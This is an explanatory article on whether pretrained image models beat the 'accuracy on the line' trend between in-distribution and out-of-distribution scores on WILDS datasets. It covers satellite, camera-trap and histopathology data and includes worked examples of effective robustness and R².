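# Do pretrained models beat the accuracy trend line on WILDS datasets?

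## What are the accuracy line and effective robustness?

When researchers test many machine-learning models both on data like their training data and on data from another source, the second score is usually lower, but the pairs of scores often fall close to a straight line. This pattern is called accuracy on the line, and it means that a model's first score predicts its second score well. A few models do better on the second test than the line predicts, and researchers call the difference effective robustness. Most of the models known for it were first trained on very large outside datasets. However, much of the evidence comes from photographs of everyday objects, and it is less clear how far it applies to data such as the satellite images, wildlife camera photos and tumour slides in the WILDS benchmark.

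### One model, two test sets

Developers normally test a model on data much like its training data, then use it on data that differs. Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, give a recent example of the drop in performance that can follow. They built classifiers for white blood cells on top of 15 existing image models, using pictures from a single source. They measured performance with macro F1, which scores each cell type on how many of its members the classifier finds and how many of its labels are right, then averages over the types. On held-out pictures from the same source, every classifier scored at least 0.98 out of 1. On three datasets from other scanners and laboratories, the scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.70. The classifier that ranked first on the same-source pictures ranked tenth of 15 on one of these three datasets.

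A test set is in-distribution (ID) when it comes from the same distribution as the training set, for example when both are random samples from one collection of images. It is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different source, such as a new hospital, camera or year. Both labels are relative to a particular training set, so the same image can be ID for one model and OOD for another, and an OOD image need not look strange.

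If only one model is tested, a ten-point drop on the new test set might mean that the model is brittle, or just that the test set is harder for every model. Comparing many models on the same two test sets helps distinguish these explanations.

### From many models to a line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual procedure. Researchers train many models on samples from one training distribution, varying the architecture, optimisation method, random seed and amount of data. They score every model on an in-distribution (ID) test set and an out-of-distribution (OOD) test set, then plot each model as a point, with its ID score on the horizontal axis and its OOD score on the vertical. The paper's experiments covered more than 3,000 models. If models did equally well on both test sets, the points would lie on the diagonal. They usually lie below it, and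 the important question is whether they form a line or a loose cloud.

The accuracy line first appeared in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018), which examined whether years of tuning against the same test images had inflated published scores. CIFAR-10 is a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. The team repeated the original collection procedure, gathered about 2,000 new pictures and ran 30 models on them. The accuracy of widely used networks fell from about 93% on the old test set to about 85% on the new one. The best models lost the least accuracy, whereas overuse of the old test set would be expected to hurt the most recent and most heavily tuned models most. The new scores followed a straight line, given by 1.62 times the old accuracy minus 65.5 percentage points.

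A year later, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) did the same for ImageNet, a far larger benchmark with 1,000 classes. The best model's accuracy dropped from 83% to 72% on 10,000 new photographs, but the models' ranking hardly changed. The fitted slope was 1.11 on ImageNet and, with an updated set of models, 1.69 on CIFAR-10, so each extra point of accuracy on the old test set corresponded, on average, to more than one extra point on the new one.

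A straight line in plain percentages can, however, predict accuracies below 0% or above 100%. The second CIFAR-10 formula, which subtracts 72.7 points, would give a model with 40% accuracy on the old test set about −5% on the new one. Researchers therefore apply the probit transform to both axes, replacing each score *p* with Φ⁻¹(*p*), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A score of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. This stretches the ends of the scale, so going from 50% to 55% covers a distance of 0.13, while going from 94% to 99% covers 0.77. That fits the intuition that the last few points are the hardest to gain. On this scale, Recht and colleagues got a better fit over ImageNet models with accuracies from 21% to 83%, and Miller and colleagues also report much more precise lines.

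Recht and colleagues also offer a toy model in which the probit scale is the natural one. Suppose each image has a difficulty τ, and that the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Suppose each classifier has a skill *s*, and gets an image right with probability Φ(*s* − τ). Averaging over the images gives an accuracy of

Φ( (*s* − μ) / √(σ² + 1) ).

The probit transform removes the outer Φ, leaving a linear function of skill. A second test set with its own μ and σ gives another linear function of the same skill, so the two transformed accuracies must lie on a line when plotted against each other. A harder second test set lowers the line, and one with more varied difficulty flattens it. The team offered this as an illustration of how the pattern could arise, not as the true explanation.

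*Data Curation Matters* (2025) notes that researchers usually report R² to judge how well a line fits the points. R² is the share of the variation in OOD scores that the line accounts for, and for a straight-line fit it equals the square of the correlation. It is 1 when every point is on the line and near 0 when the ID score hardly helps predict the OOD score. Miller and colleagues report an R² of 0.996 for 219 models on ImageNet and its remake. R² can be high even when every model does much worse under the shift, since all of them could lose 20 points and still fall on a line. It also depends on the spread of ID scores, so the same amount of scatter around the line gives a higher R² when ID scores run from 30% to 95% than when they run from 90% to 95%.

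### The surplus above the line

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) used the line to measure robustness. When a method raises accuracy on the ordinary test set, the line predicts a gain on the shifted test set too. Papers often cited gains on shifted test sets as evidence of robustness, even though the line could account for some or all of the improvement. The same issue arises in *CNS-Bench* (2025), where larger versions of an image classifier lost less accuracy under shift. Their better ID accuracy explained the difference, with no separate benefit from size.

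Taori and colleagues illustrate the problem with two hypothetical models. One scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one. The other scores 90% and 76%. The second wins on the shifted data by a point, but it loses 14 points on the way there, against 5 for the first. Ranking by OOD accuracy alone hides this. Their solution was to ask how a model compares with what is normal for its ID accuracy. Let β(*x*) be the OOD accuracy that the trend line predicts for a model with ID accuracy *x*. The effective robustness of a model *f* is then

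ρ(*f*) = acc_OOD(*f*) − β(acc_ID(*f*)).

On a plot this is the vertical distance from the model to the line, converted back into percentage points. A model on the line has ρ = 0, and a model below it has a negative value. (Taori and colleagues used the logit transform, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), in place of the probit. The two curves have nearly the same shape.)

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose the trend line on probit axes has slope 0.9 and intercept −0.3. An ID accuracy of 80% becomes Φ⁻¹(0.80) = 0.842. Multiplying by 0.9 and subtracting 0.3 gives 0.457, and Φ(0.457) is 67.6%. A model that scores 80% ID and 72% OOD therefore has an effective robustness of about 4.4 points. Here it is beside three other invented models on the same two test sets:

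| Invented model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Gap | Predicted OOD | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 80% | 67.6% | 12.4 | 67.6% | 0 |
| Above the line | 80% | 72.0% | 8.0 | 67.6% | 4.4 |
| Strong but typical | 95% | 88.1% | 6.9 | 88.1% | 0 |
| Weak but above the line | 60% | 52.0% | 8.0 | 47.1% | 4.9 |

The strong model has the smallest gap and by far the highest OOD accuracy, but it has no effective robustness because it does exactly as well as expected for a model with 95% ID accuracy. The weak model has the most effective robustness, but nobody would choose it. A hospital therefore can't use effective robustness to decide which model to buy. Researchers can use it to check whether a training method changes the relation between ID and OOD accuracy or only moves models further along the same line.

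For that reason, Taori and colleagues paired effective robustness with relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy when a method is applied to a given model. One can be positive while the other is negative. On a test built from nearly identical video frames, models hardened against deliberately misleading pixel changes averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness, but the hardening lowered accuracy on that test by 8.5 points relative to ordinary ResNet-50 networks, a common design.

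A model's effective robustness depends on which models define the line. Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models but fitted β only to the 78 standard ones, which had no special robustness training and no data beyond the usual training set. Including the other models would have pulled the line towards them. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* that the baseline models must also cover a range from low to high accuracy. The blood-cell classifiers do not, since all 15 ID scores lie between 0.98 and 0.997, too narrow a range to fit a line reliably.

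Most of the methods that Taori and colleagues tested left models on the line. The main exception was training on much larger and more varied data, but even that gave only small gains on the remade ImageNet test set. A network trained on 11,000 classes was 2.1 points above the line, several trained on a billion Instagram images were about 1.5 points above it, and another trained on 300 million images was 0.23 points below it. Andreassen and colleagues likewise note that most effectively robust models had large-scale pretraining, but most models with such pretraining were not effectively robust.

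### The WILDS benchmark

The ImageNet variants are mostly photographs of everyday things. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets from areas where distribution shift is a practical problem, including drug discovery, crop monitoring and the moderation of online comments. In some, the test data come from sources absent from training. In others, the sources are the same, but models are judged by their score on the group they do worst on. The team kept only datasets on which standard models did clearly worse after the shift, so WILDS cannot show how common such drops are. Of the three WILDS image datasets that matter most here, Miller and colleagues found a trend line on two but not on the third.

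FMoW-WILDS consists of satellite images, and the task is to classify the use of a building or piece of land into one of 62 categories, such as shopping mall or road bridge. Training images date from 2002 to 2013 and OOD test images from 2016 to 2018. Both cover the same five world regions, and the main score is accuracy in the region where the model does worst. That choice makes a large difference because, in the baseline results of Koh and colleagues, average accuracy fell only from 59.7% to 53.0% across the years, while accuracy on African images fell from 69.1% to 32.3%.

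iWildCam-WILDS holds photographs from motion-triggered cameras, which ecologists use to monitor animals. There are 182 classes, one of them "empty", which accounts for about a third of the images. The OOD test set comes from 48 cameras that are absent from training, with their own backgrounds, lighting, angles and mix of species. The ID test set comes from the training cameras on other days. Koh and colleagues use macro F1 as the main score because the rare species are often the ones that conservationists most need to count, and plain accuracy would barely register them.

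Camelyon17-WILDS contains small patches of microscope slides of lymph nodes, taken from breast cancer patients at five Dutch hospitals. The task is to predict whether the centre of a patch contains any tumour. Three hospitals supply the training data, a fourth supplies a validation set for tuning, and a fifth supplies the OOD test set. Koh and colleagues picked the fifth because its patches looked the most different. Half the patches in each set contain tumour, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy. The dataset has an ID validation set but no ID test set. The ID validation patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches, so they closely resemble the training data.

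| | FMoW-WILDS | iWildCam-WILDS | Camelyon17-WILDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 76,863 | 129,809 | 302,436 |
| ID evaluation images | 11,327 | 8,154 | 33,560 |
| OOD test images | 22,108 | 42,791 | 85,054 |
| Main score | Worst-region accuracy | Macro F1 | Average accuracy |
| Baseline, ID | 58.3 | 47.0 | 93.2 |
| Baseline, OOD | 32.3 | 31.0 | 70.3 |

Some of each gap could be due to harder test images. Koh and colleagues checked this on FMoW-WILDS by replacing half of the training images with later ones, keeping the total the same. Worst-region accuracy on the later test images rose from 32.3% to 48.6%, which suggests that much of the loss comes from the mismatch between training and test data. Effective robustness largely avoids the problem because every model is tested on the same two test sets, so the line already accounts for any extra difficulty.

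### Ways of using a pretrained model

A model trained from scratch starts with random weights and learns only from the task's own training set. A pretrained model has already learned from a large outside dataset and can be applied to a new task in several ways. Fine-tuning continues training on the task's data and adjusts all the weights. A linear probe keeps the pretrained network frozen, uses it to turn each image into a list of numbers (its features), and trains only a linear classifier on those. The blood-cell classifiers of Sharma and Tapadiva were linear probes.

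Zero-shot use involves no training on the task. CLIP, a family of models trained to match web images with their captions, can be used this way. The user describes each class in words, and the model picks the description that best matches the image. An ordinary classifier can also be used zero-shot if it was trained on classes that match the task's. Miller and colleagues ran ImageNet models on CIFAR-10 images by restricting their predictions to the ImageNet classes that correspond to the ten in CIFAR-10.

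Pretraining makes "in-distribution" (ID) ambiguous, since the model has learned from two datasets. Miller and colleagues always use ID to refer to the task's own training set, even for a zero-shot model that never used it, which keeps all models on the same axes. Under this convention, a model may have already seen the OOD data during pretraining. In the blood-cell study, one family of models was pretrained on data that included all three OOD datasets.

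Koh and colleagues' standard models for FMoW-WILDS and iWildCam-WILDS were pretrained on ImageNet, while those for Camelyon17-WILDS were trained from scratch. A line through the FMoW or iWildCam baselines would already include any effect of ImageNet pretraining, so measuring that effect requires a separate set of models trained from scratch.

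## Which WILDS datasets show a line?

FMoW-WILDS, a satellite image dataset, has a trend line almost as tight as those on the remakes of ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The line on iWildCam-WILDS, a wildlife dataset, is looser, and it hardly appeared in the dataset's first release. RxRx1-WILDS, a dataset of cell microscope images, also seems to have a line, but Camelyon17-WILDS has no stable one. These results come from Miller and colleagues and from *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022). Neither group measured the relation on the other six WILDS datasets.

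### The models

Miller and colleagues trained 592 models on FMoW-WILDS, 461 on Camelyon17-WILDS and 197 on iWildCam-WILDS. Most were convolutional networks, the usual design for image recognition at the time, ranging from AlexNet (2012) to networks designed by automated search. The team trained some from scratch and fine-tuned others from ImageNet weights. For FMoW-WILDS they added older methods that work directly on pixel values, such as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The variety matters because a line through a few similar networks might only show that similar networks behave alike.

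The main line fits use part of each collection: 162 models on FMoW-WILDS and 129 on iWildCam-WILDS.

### Satellite images

On FMoW-WILDS, the line has an R² of 0.984. On the probit scale, a model's OOD accuracy therefore typically differs from the value predicted by its ID accuracy by about 13% of the standard deviation across models (√(1 − R²) ≈ 0.13).

Miller and colleagues checked the result on two sets of later images, from 2013 to 2016 and from 2016 to 2018. On each set they computed average accuracy and accuracy in the worst region. After dropping models with less than 10% ID accuracy, which add noise, they found an R² of at least 0.98 in all four cases.

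The result for the worst region is more surprising. The horizontal axis shows accuracy on images from the whole world, while the vertical axis usually shows accuracy on African images alone, so the place changes as well as the date. Africa also has fewer training images than any other region except Oceania. Overall ID accuracy still predicts how well a model will do in the worst region. The predicted accuracy is often low; the baseline model of Koh and colleagues, for example, scored only 32.3% there.

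Miller and colleagues then tried to move models off the line. They used a random forest, a simple classifier built on random image features, and a ResNet, and varied three things:

- **Settings.** They changed the number and depth of the trees, the number of random features, and the ResNet's size and learning rate, among others. The ResNets had between 18 and 101 layers.
- **Training time.** They tested the ResNets after every one of 70 passes through the training data.
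- **Amount of data.** They trained on random subsets of 1,000 to 50,000 images, out of the full 76,863.

All of these changes moved models along the line without shifting it. R² stayed above 0.99 for average accuracy and above 0.91 for worst-region accuracy. A model trained on 1,000 images is much less accurate than one trained on the full set, but its OOD accuracy is about what the line predicts from its ID accuracy. Longer training and more data of the same kind can therefore raise OOD accuracy on FMoW-WILDS without producing effective robustness.

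Baek and colleagues reanalysed 161 neural networks from the same collection, using average accuracy, and found an R² of 0.998. Because they used the same networks, this is not an independent replication. They also published the line, which has a slope of 0.952 and an intercept of −0.163 on probit axes. The baseline of Koh and colleagues falls close to this line. Its average ID accuracy of 59.7% is 0.246 on the probit scale, and 0.952 × 0.246 − 0.163 = 0.071, which corresponds to an OOD accuracy of 52.8%, compared with the 53.0% that Koh and colleagues measured.

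Miller and colleagues conjecture that such a line predicts OOD accuracy on FMoW-WILDS to within one percentage point. The conjecture covers only models trained on the task's own training set in the ordinary way, by minimising the average error on that set. They call their many models evidence for the conjecture, not proof.

### Wildlife photographs

The linear fit is weaker on iWildCam-WILDS. Miller and colleagues trained ten network architectures both from scratch and from ImageNet weights. They varied the learning rate and the strength of weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. They fitted the two groups separately because the pretrained models follow a different line. R² was 0.881 for 66 pretrained models and 0.536 for 63 trained from scratch.

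By the same calculation as before, the typical distance from the line is 34% of the overall spread for the pretrained models and 68% for those trained from scratch. Knowing the ID score of a model trained from scratch therefore removes only about a third of the uncertainty about its OOD score. This makes effective robustness harder to measure, because the models trained from scratch are the natural baseline. A surplus of a point or two above such a loose line could easily be chance.

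Much of the looseness probably comes from macro F1, which gives every species equal weight, even though many species in iWildCam-WILDS have ten or fewer photographs in the test set. Suppose a test set contains 100 species, one of them with only two photographs, and a model recognises one of the two and never applies that label to anything else. Its F1 score for that species is 0.67. Recognising the other photograph too would raise that score to 1 and macro F1 by a third of a percentage point. The same photograph would change plain accuracy on the 42,791 OOD test images by about 0.002 percentage points.

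To show how uncertain the scores are, Miller and colleagues devised a rough confidence interval. For each species with *n* test photographs, they computed the standard 95% interval for a success rate when half of *n* attempts succeed, which is where such intervals are about as wide as they get. They used half its width, δ, as the margin of error for that species' F1 score. With ten photographs the margin is about 31 percentage points either way, and with 1,000 it is about 3. They then averaged over the *C* species in the test set to get an interval for macro F1 of

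mean F1 ± (mean δ) / √*C*.

If 100 species had an average margin of 20 points, for example, the margin for macro F1 would be 2 points. Dividing by √*C* assumes that errors on different species are independent, which is not quite true, because labeling a deer as a fox lowers the scores of both species. The more common approach is to draw many random samples from the test set and recompute the score on each, but this works badly here because some rare species drop out of the samples, which biases the result.

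The resulting intervals are fairly wide. Among models trained without weight decay, every model's interval crossed its group's line except that of AlexNet trained from scratch, which fell slightly below. Measurement error could therefore account for most of the scatter among those models, although intervals this wide would also hide moderate departures from the line. Weight decay accounts for some of the scatter across all the models, since fine-tuned models trained with it tend to lie above those trained without it.

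Incorrect labels are another source of noise. A camera trap takes a burst of pictures when something moves, and the annotators labelled whole bursts. If an animal walks out of view halfway through, the remaining frames are empty but still labelled with the animal's name, so a model that correctly predicts "empty" is marked wrong. Miller and colleagues addressed this with MegaDetector, a program that finds animals in camera-trap pictures. They trained their models on the usual data and labels, but tested them only on frames labelled as empty and frames in which MegaDetector had found something with at least 95% confidence.

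The filter raised R² by only 0.01 or 0.02, so these wrong labels explain little of the scatter. It also makes the test somewhat easier, because it presumably removes images where the animal is hard to see as well as images wrongly labeled as containing one. Macro F1 scores from this study are therefore not directly comparable with scores on the full test set.

Baek and colleagues, however, count iWildCam-WILDS among the datasets without a linear relation. They fitted 157 of the same team's models together, 81 of them pretrained, using plain accuracy, and got an R² of 0.738. They also report that pretrained models and models trained from scratch follow the same trend, whereas Miller and colleagues found two different trends using macro F1. Baek and colleagues called an R² of 0.95 or more strong and 0.75 or less weak, but they chose these cutoffs only as a convenient way to sort eight datasets.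 An R² of 0.881 falls between the two. It seems fair to say that iWildCam-WILDS has a trend whose strength depends on the score and on which models are fitted together.

### How the first version of iWildCam-WILDS hid the line

The two versions of iWildCam-WILDS differ in how they separate the training images from the ID test images. Version 1.0 split pictures from the training cameras between the two sets at random. Because the cameras shoot in bursts, many ID test pictures had a near-copy in the training set, showing the same animal a moment earlier or later. Version 2.0, which came with release 1.1 of WILDS, divides the pictures by date, so a burst can't end up in both sets. The OOD test works the same way in both versions.

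On version 1.0, Miller and colleagues found a much weaker relation between ID and OOD scores. The fine-tuned models formed a nearly vertical band because their ID scores were uniformly high while their OOD scores varied widely. From that plot alone, one might conclude that ID performance barely predicts performance on new cameras.

A simple calculation shows how near-copies can produce such a band. Suppose that 80% of the ID test images have a near-copy in the training set. Let *m* be a model's accuracy on those images and *a* its accuracy on fresh images from the same cameras. Its measured ID accuracy is then

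0.8*m* + 0.2*a*.

Here are three invented models, with plain accuracy in place of macro F1 to keep the arithmetic simple:

| Invented model | Fresh ID images (*a*) | Images with a near-copy (*m*) | Measured ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 99% | 87.2% | 25% |
| B | 55% | 93% | 85.4% | 37% |
| C | 70% | 96% | 90.8% | 50% |

The near-copies inflate every ID score. Model A recognises only 40% of fresh images but scores 87.2% on the test, because it can memorise the training pictures and reuse the answers. The near-copies also narrow the gaps between models' scores. A and C differ by 30 points on fresh images, but these make up only a fifth of the test, so they add only 6 points to the gap in measured scores.

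Once the real differences have shrunk this much, small differences in memorisation can outweigh them. Model A scores higher than B on the ID test, even though B is better on both fresh images and new cameras. The three models' ID accuracies are within 5.4 points of each other, while their OOD accuracies span 25 points, so they form a steep, disorderly band on a graph. If a split by date removed all the near-copies, the ID accuracies would be 40%, 55% and 70%, and OOD accuracy would rise steadily with ID accuracy.

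Squeezing the range of ID scores weakens the correlation even if all models memorise equally well, because measurement noise doesn't shrink along with the real differences. Suppose the models' true ID scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, measurement adds a random error of 3 points, and the true ID score determines the OOD score exactly. The best possible R² is 10² / (10² + 3²), or 0.92. If near-copies reduce the standard deviation to 2 points and the error stays at 3, the best possible R² drops to 2² / (2² + 3²), or 0.31. Macro F1 is already noisy on this dataset, so a similar drop in R² would leave little correlation.

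The comparison between the versions was not perfectly controlled. For version 1.0 the team used smaller images, slightly different learning rates and training times, and no MegaDetector filter. They are still confident that the split is the main cause. The filter, at least, can't be the main cause, because it barely changed R² on version 2.0.

Version 2.0 still contains some near-duplicates. A fixed camera that photographs an empty scene at noon on two consecutive days produces almost the same image twice, and a split by date can put one in the training set and the other in the test set. Miller and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why iWildCam-WILDS shows more scatter than other datasets, but they did not test it. The direct effect on macro F1 should be limited, because "empty" is one class among many. The effect could be larger under plain accuracy, where empty frames count for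 about a third of the score, and may have contributed to the weaker fit that Baek and colleagues found.

The two versions also show that the new environment isn't always the reason a line is missing. They use the same unseen cameras and differ only in how ID performance is measured. The ID measurement may also be the problem in Camelyon17-WILDS, where the ID patches come from the same slides as the training patches.

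### The other datasets

RxRx1-WILDS is the only other dataset with a published result. The task is to identify which of 1,139 genetic changes the cells in a microscope image have undergone. The test images come from new experimental batches, which can look different even when the biology is the same. Baek and colleagues trained 36 models on it, 16 of them pretrained on ImageNet, and describe the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy as strong. Their models vary in optimiser and weight decay but cover only three architectures, two of them ResNets of different sizes. That is much less variety than on FMoW-WILDS, so a different kind of model might still lie off the line.

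The evidence for two text datasets, Amazon-WILDS and CivilComments-WILDS, is only indirect. In Amazon-WILDS, models predict the star rating of a product review, and the test reviews come from new reviewers. In CivilComments-WILDS, models decide whether an online comment is toxic, and the benchmark scores them on the demographic group where they do worst. Worst-group scores can still follow a line, as the worst-region results on FMoW-WILDS show. Lines also occur with text. Baek and colleagues cite earlier work in which question-answering models' F1 scores on familiar and unfamiliar texts often follow a line. They looked at 99 such models that had learned from Wikipedia paragraphs and then answered questions about Amazon reviews. Amazon-WILDS also uses Amazon reviews, but its task is different.

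Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, studied the related problem of ranking models by OOD accuracy without OOD labels, using six WILDS datasets. One method they tested picks a threshold for the model's confidence so that the share of ID examples above it equals the model's ID accuracy. It then uses the share of OOD examples above that threshold as the predicted OOD accuracy. The rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy, which is 1 when the two orders match, was 0.98 on RxRx1, 0.96 on FMoW, 0.81 on CivilComments, 0.75 on Amazon, 0.67 on iWildCam and 0.30 on Camelyon17.

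These are not correlations between ID and OOD accuracy, because the method also uses the unlabelled OOD data. Still, the two datasets with the clearest lines come first and the one without a stable line comes last, so CivilComments and Amazon may also show some relation between the two accuracies. This evidence is weak, because on CivilComments other methods in the same benchmark had rank correlations from −0.85 to 0.82.

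The four remaining datasets don't fit the usual plot without some adaptation. In PovertyMap-WILDS, models predict a number, the asset wealth of an area in a satellite image, so there is no accuracy to plot on a probit scale. In GlobalWheat-WILDS, models draw boxes around wheat heads in field photographs. Models for OGB-MolPCBA predict how molecules will behave in biological tests, and Koh and colleagues score them by average precision, which measures how well a model ranks active molecules above inactive ones. Py150-WILDS is a code-completion task with test code from new software repositories. Any of these datasets could show a line, but the results on FMoW-WILDS and iWildCam-WILDS are weak evidence about tasks and scores this different.

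The table gives the published R² values between ID and OOD scores on probit axes, with the number of models in brackets where the study states it for that fit. A dash means the study did not include the dataset. For iWildCam-WILDS, the first results column uses macro F1 and the second uses plain accuracy.

| Dataset | Task | What changes in the OOD test | Miller and colleagues | Baek and colleagues |
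|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | Land or building use | Year and region | 0.984 (162) | 0.998 (161) |
| iWildCam | Animal species | Camera | 0.881 pretrained (66); 0.536 from scratch (63) | 0.738, both together (157) |
| Camelyon17 | Tumour in tissue | Hospital | 0.40 from scratch | 0.263 (269) |
| RxRx1 | Genetic change in cells | Experimental batch | – | Described as strong (36) |
| Amazon | Star rating of a review | Reviewer | – | – |
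| CivilComments | Toxicity of a comment | Demographic group | – | – |
| PovertyMap | Asset wealth of an area | Country; urban or rural | – | – |
| GlobalWheat | Location of wheat heads | Place and time | – | – |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Results of biological tests | Core structure of the molecule | – | – |
| Py150 | Code completion | Software repository | – | – |

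## Why is there no stable line on the hospital data?

Camelyon17-WILDS is the clearest exception in WILDS to accuracy on the line. Among the networks that Miller and colleagues trained on its tumour patches, those with about 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% (no drop) at the new hospital. Colour seems to be the main cause, because hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, and models with the same ID accuracy can depend on colour to very different degrees. The small number of slides probably makes the scatter worse.

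Effective robustness means little without a stable line. A pretrained model with 95% ID accuracy and 90% OOD accuracy might lie well above a line fitted to the hospital results, but so would some models trained from scratch.

### What makes the fit better or worse

The first set of models was made up of standard image networks and simpler classifiers built on random image features, all trained from scratch with several random seeds. A seed determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training images. Miller and colleagues then varied the training to see whether a line would appear. The table gives R² between ID and OOD accuracy. A dash means they reported only the averaged result.

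| Models | R², single runs | R², averaged over ten seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch until convergence | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Stopped early using ID validation data | – | 0.77 |
| Stopped early using OOD validation data | – | 0.46 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet, then fine-tuned | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Trained with colour augmentation | 0.77 | 0.95 |

Random differences between training runs can't explain most of the scatter. In the first row, the line leaves 60% of the variation in OOD scores unexplained. If all of that were independent noise, averaging ten runs would cut it to a tenth, and R² would rise to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.06), or about 0.87. Instead, R² stayed at 0.39, so some kinds of model must do consistently better or worse at the new hospital than their ID accuracy suggests.

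Early stopping keeps the version of a network that did best on a validation set during training. Early stopping on the ID validation set raised R² from 0.39 to 0.77, so much of the scatter depends on when training ends. The reason is unclear, but networks may keep changing which features they rely on late in training, when their ID accuracy hardly changes. The ID scores come from the same validation patches used for early stopping.

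Early stopping on the OOD validation set, which comes from a fourth hospital, raised R² only to 0.46. Tuning a model on one unfamiliar hospital evidently makes its accuracy at another only slightly more predictable.

ImageNet pretraining didn't produce a stable line either. The fine-tuned networks started with general visual features, but their OOD accuracy still varied widely, and R² was only 0.05. This suggests that a lack of such features isn't the only reason networks trained from scratch behave erratically.

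Colour augmentation, which randomly changes the colours of the patches during training to imitate the differences between hospitals, helped the most. It raised average OOD accuracy considerably and brought R² to 0.77, or 0.95 after averaging over seeds. By the same calculation as before, averaging would have brought R² to 0.97 if luck explained all the remaining scatter, so most of that scatter seems to be luck.

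Augmentation also narrowed the range of ID accuracy, since all the augmented models scored fairly high. A narrower range normally lowers R², so it can't be the reason for the better fit. But it leaves open whether weaker models would fall on the same line.

### Many patches from few slides

The 85,054 patches in the OOD test set come from only ten slides. Patches from one slide show the same piece of tissue, stained and scanned in the same way, so a model that gets one of them wrong is likely to get others wrong too. The test set therefore holds much less information than 85,054 independent patches would.

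A standard formula gives the effective size of such a sample as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*),

where *n* is the number of patches, *m* is the number per slide, and *r* is the correlation between a model's errors on patches from the same slide. With about 8,500 patches per slide, even a correlation of 0.1 would reduce the effective size to about 100.

Siddique, Siddique and colleagues (2026) illustrate the resulting uncertainty in *Evidence Field for Histopathology*. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch and measured its AUC, the probability that it gives a random tumour patch a higher score than a random normal one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. To get a confidence interval, they repeatedly resampled whole patients instead of single patches. At the test hospital, which has nine patients, the AUC was 0.766, with a 95% interval from 0.500 to 0.845. If all the patches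 were independent, the interval would be only about 0.006 wide.

This uncertainty scatters models around a line when different models fail on different slides. Every model is tested on the same ten slides, so if one slide is hard for all of them, they all lose accuracy and the whole line moves down. A model that misreads one entire slide gets about a tenth of the test set wrong, whereas with thousands of slides such differences would mostly average out.

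Miller and colleagues simulated the effect with CIFAR-10 and one of its remakes, using only the airplane and cat images. They picked some images from each class and made altered copies until the test set was back to 10,000 images. With only one or two original images per class, the points fitted a line very poorly. R² rose from 0.66 to 0.94 as the number of originals grew to 100 or 500.

They then did the same to the training set and left the test sets unchanged. With only two original training images per class, R² was still 0.89. Repetitive test data therefore weakened the linear trend much more than repetitive training data did.

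The simulation shows that a small effective test set can weaken a line, but it probably doesn't show that this is the main problem on Camelyon17. Even with only one or two images per class, the simulation gave a higher R² than the 0.40 on Camelyon17, although R² values from different tasks are only roughly comparable. More importantly, colour augmentation raised R² to 0.77 on the same ten slides. If the number of slides were the main cause, changing the training images should not have helped so much.

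The ID test shares its slides with the training set, which may hide part of the relation, as near-copies did in the first version of iWildCam-WILDS. Siddique and colleagues avoided this overlap by testing on new patients from the training hospitals, and their ResNet-18 scored 91.0%. In another recent study, which doesn't state that it separated patients, a ResNet-18 reached 98.5%. The studies differ in other ways, and the test on new patients included only three, but familiar slides may well inflate the usual ID score. This could add to the scatter but can't fully explain it, since colour augmentation improved the fit without any change to the ID test.

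### How equal ID scores can hide different models

Tissue is nearly colourless under a microscope, so laboratories dye it. They usually use haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. The exact shades depend on the laboratory's procedure and on the scanner. Tumours often have large, crowded nuclei, so colour can help a model recognise them in images from the training hospitals. Cell shape and arrangement also help, and they are more likely to look the same at other hospitals.

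As an invented example, suppose a model adds up two cues, shape and colour, with weights *a* and *b* that satisfy *a*² + *b*² = 1. In the training hospitals, the cues are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with variance 1, centred on +1.33 for tumour and −1.33 for normal tissue. The model's ID accuracy is therefore Φ(1.33(*a* + *b*)). At the new hospital, colour is unrelated to tumour and varies around zero, so accuracy there is Φ(1.33*a*).

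A model with weights of 0.96 for shape and 0.28 for colour scores 95% ID and 90% OOD (at the new hospital). Swapping the weights leaves ID accuracy at 95% but lowers OOD accuracy to 64%. A third model that weights both cues equally has the highest ID accuracy, 97%, but its OOD accuracy is 83%, lower than that of the model that relies mostly on shape.

The training data can show that a colour cue works in three hospitals, but not whether it will work in a fourth. The mix of cues a network learns can depend on its architecture, settings and seed. If some architectures tend to learn particular cues whatever the seed, that would explain why averaging over seeds did not produce a line.

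Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, study this problem in general. In one experiment, they trained two identical networks on the sine function between −π and π, giving one the number *x* and the other sin *x* and cos *x*. Both had an average error of 0.3% within that range. Between π and 3π, the first network's error was 156% and the second's was still 0.3%, a difference that could not be predicted from their training results.

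They also prove a limit on what any method can learn from the training range alone. Suppose two candidate rules differ there by a root-mean-square amount ε, and the *n* training labels contain normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. For any method of choosing between the rules, there is at least one of the two that it will correctly identify with a probability of at most

Φ(√*n* · ε / 2σ).

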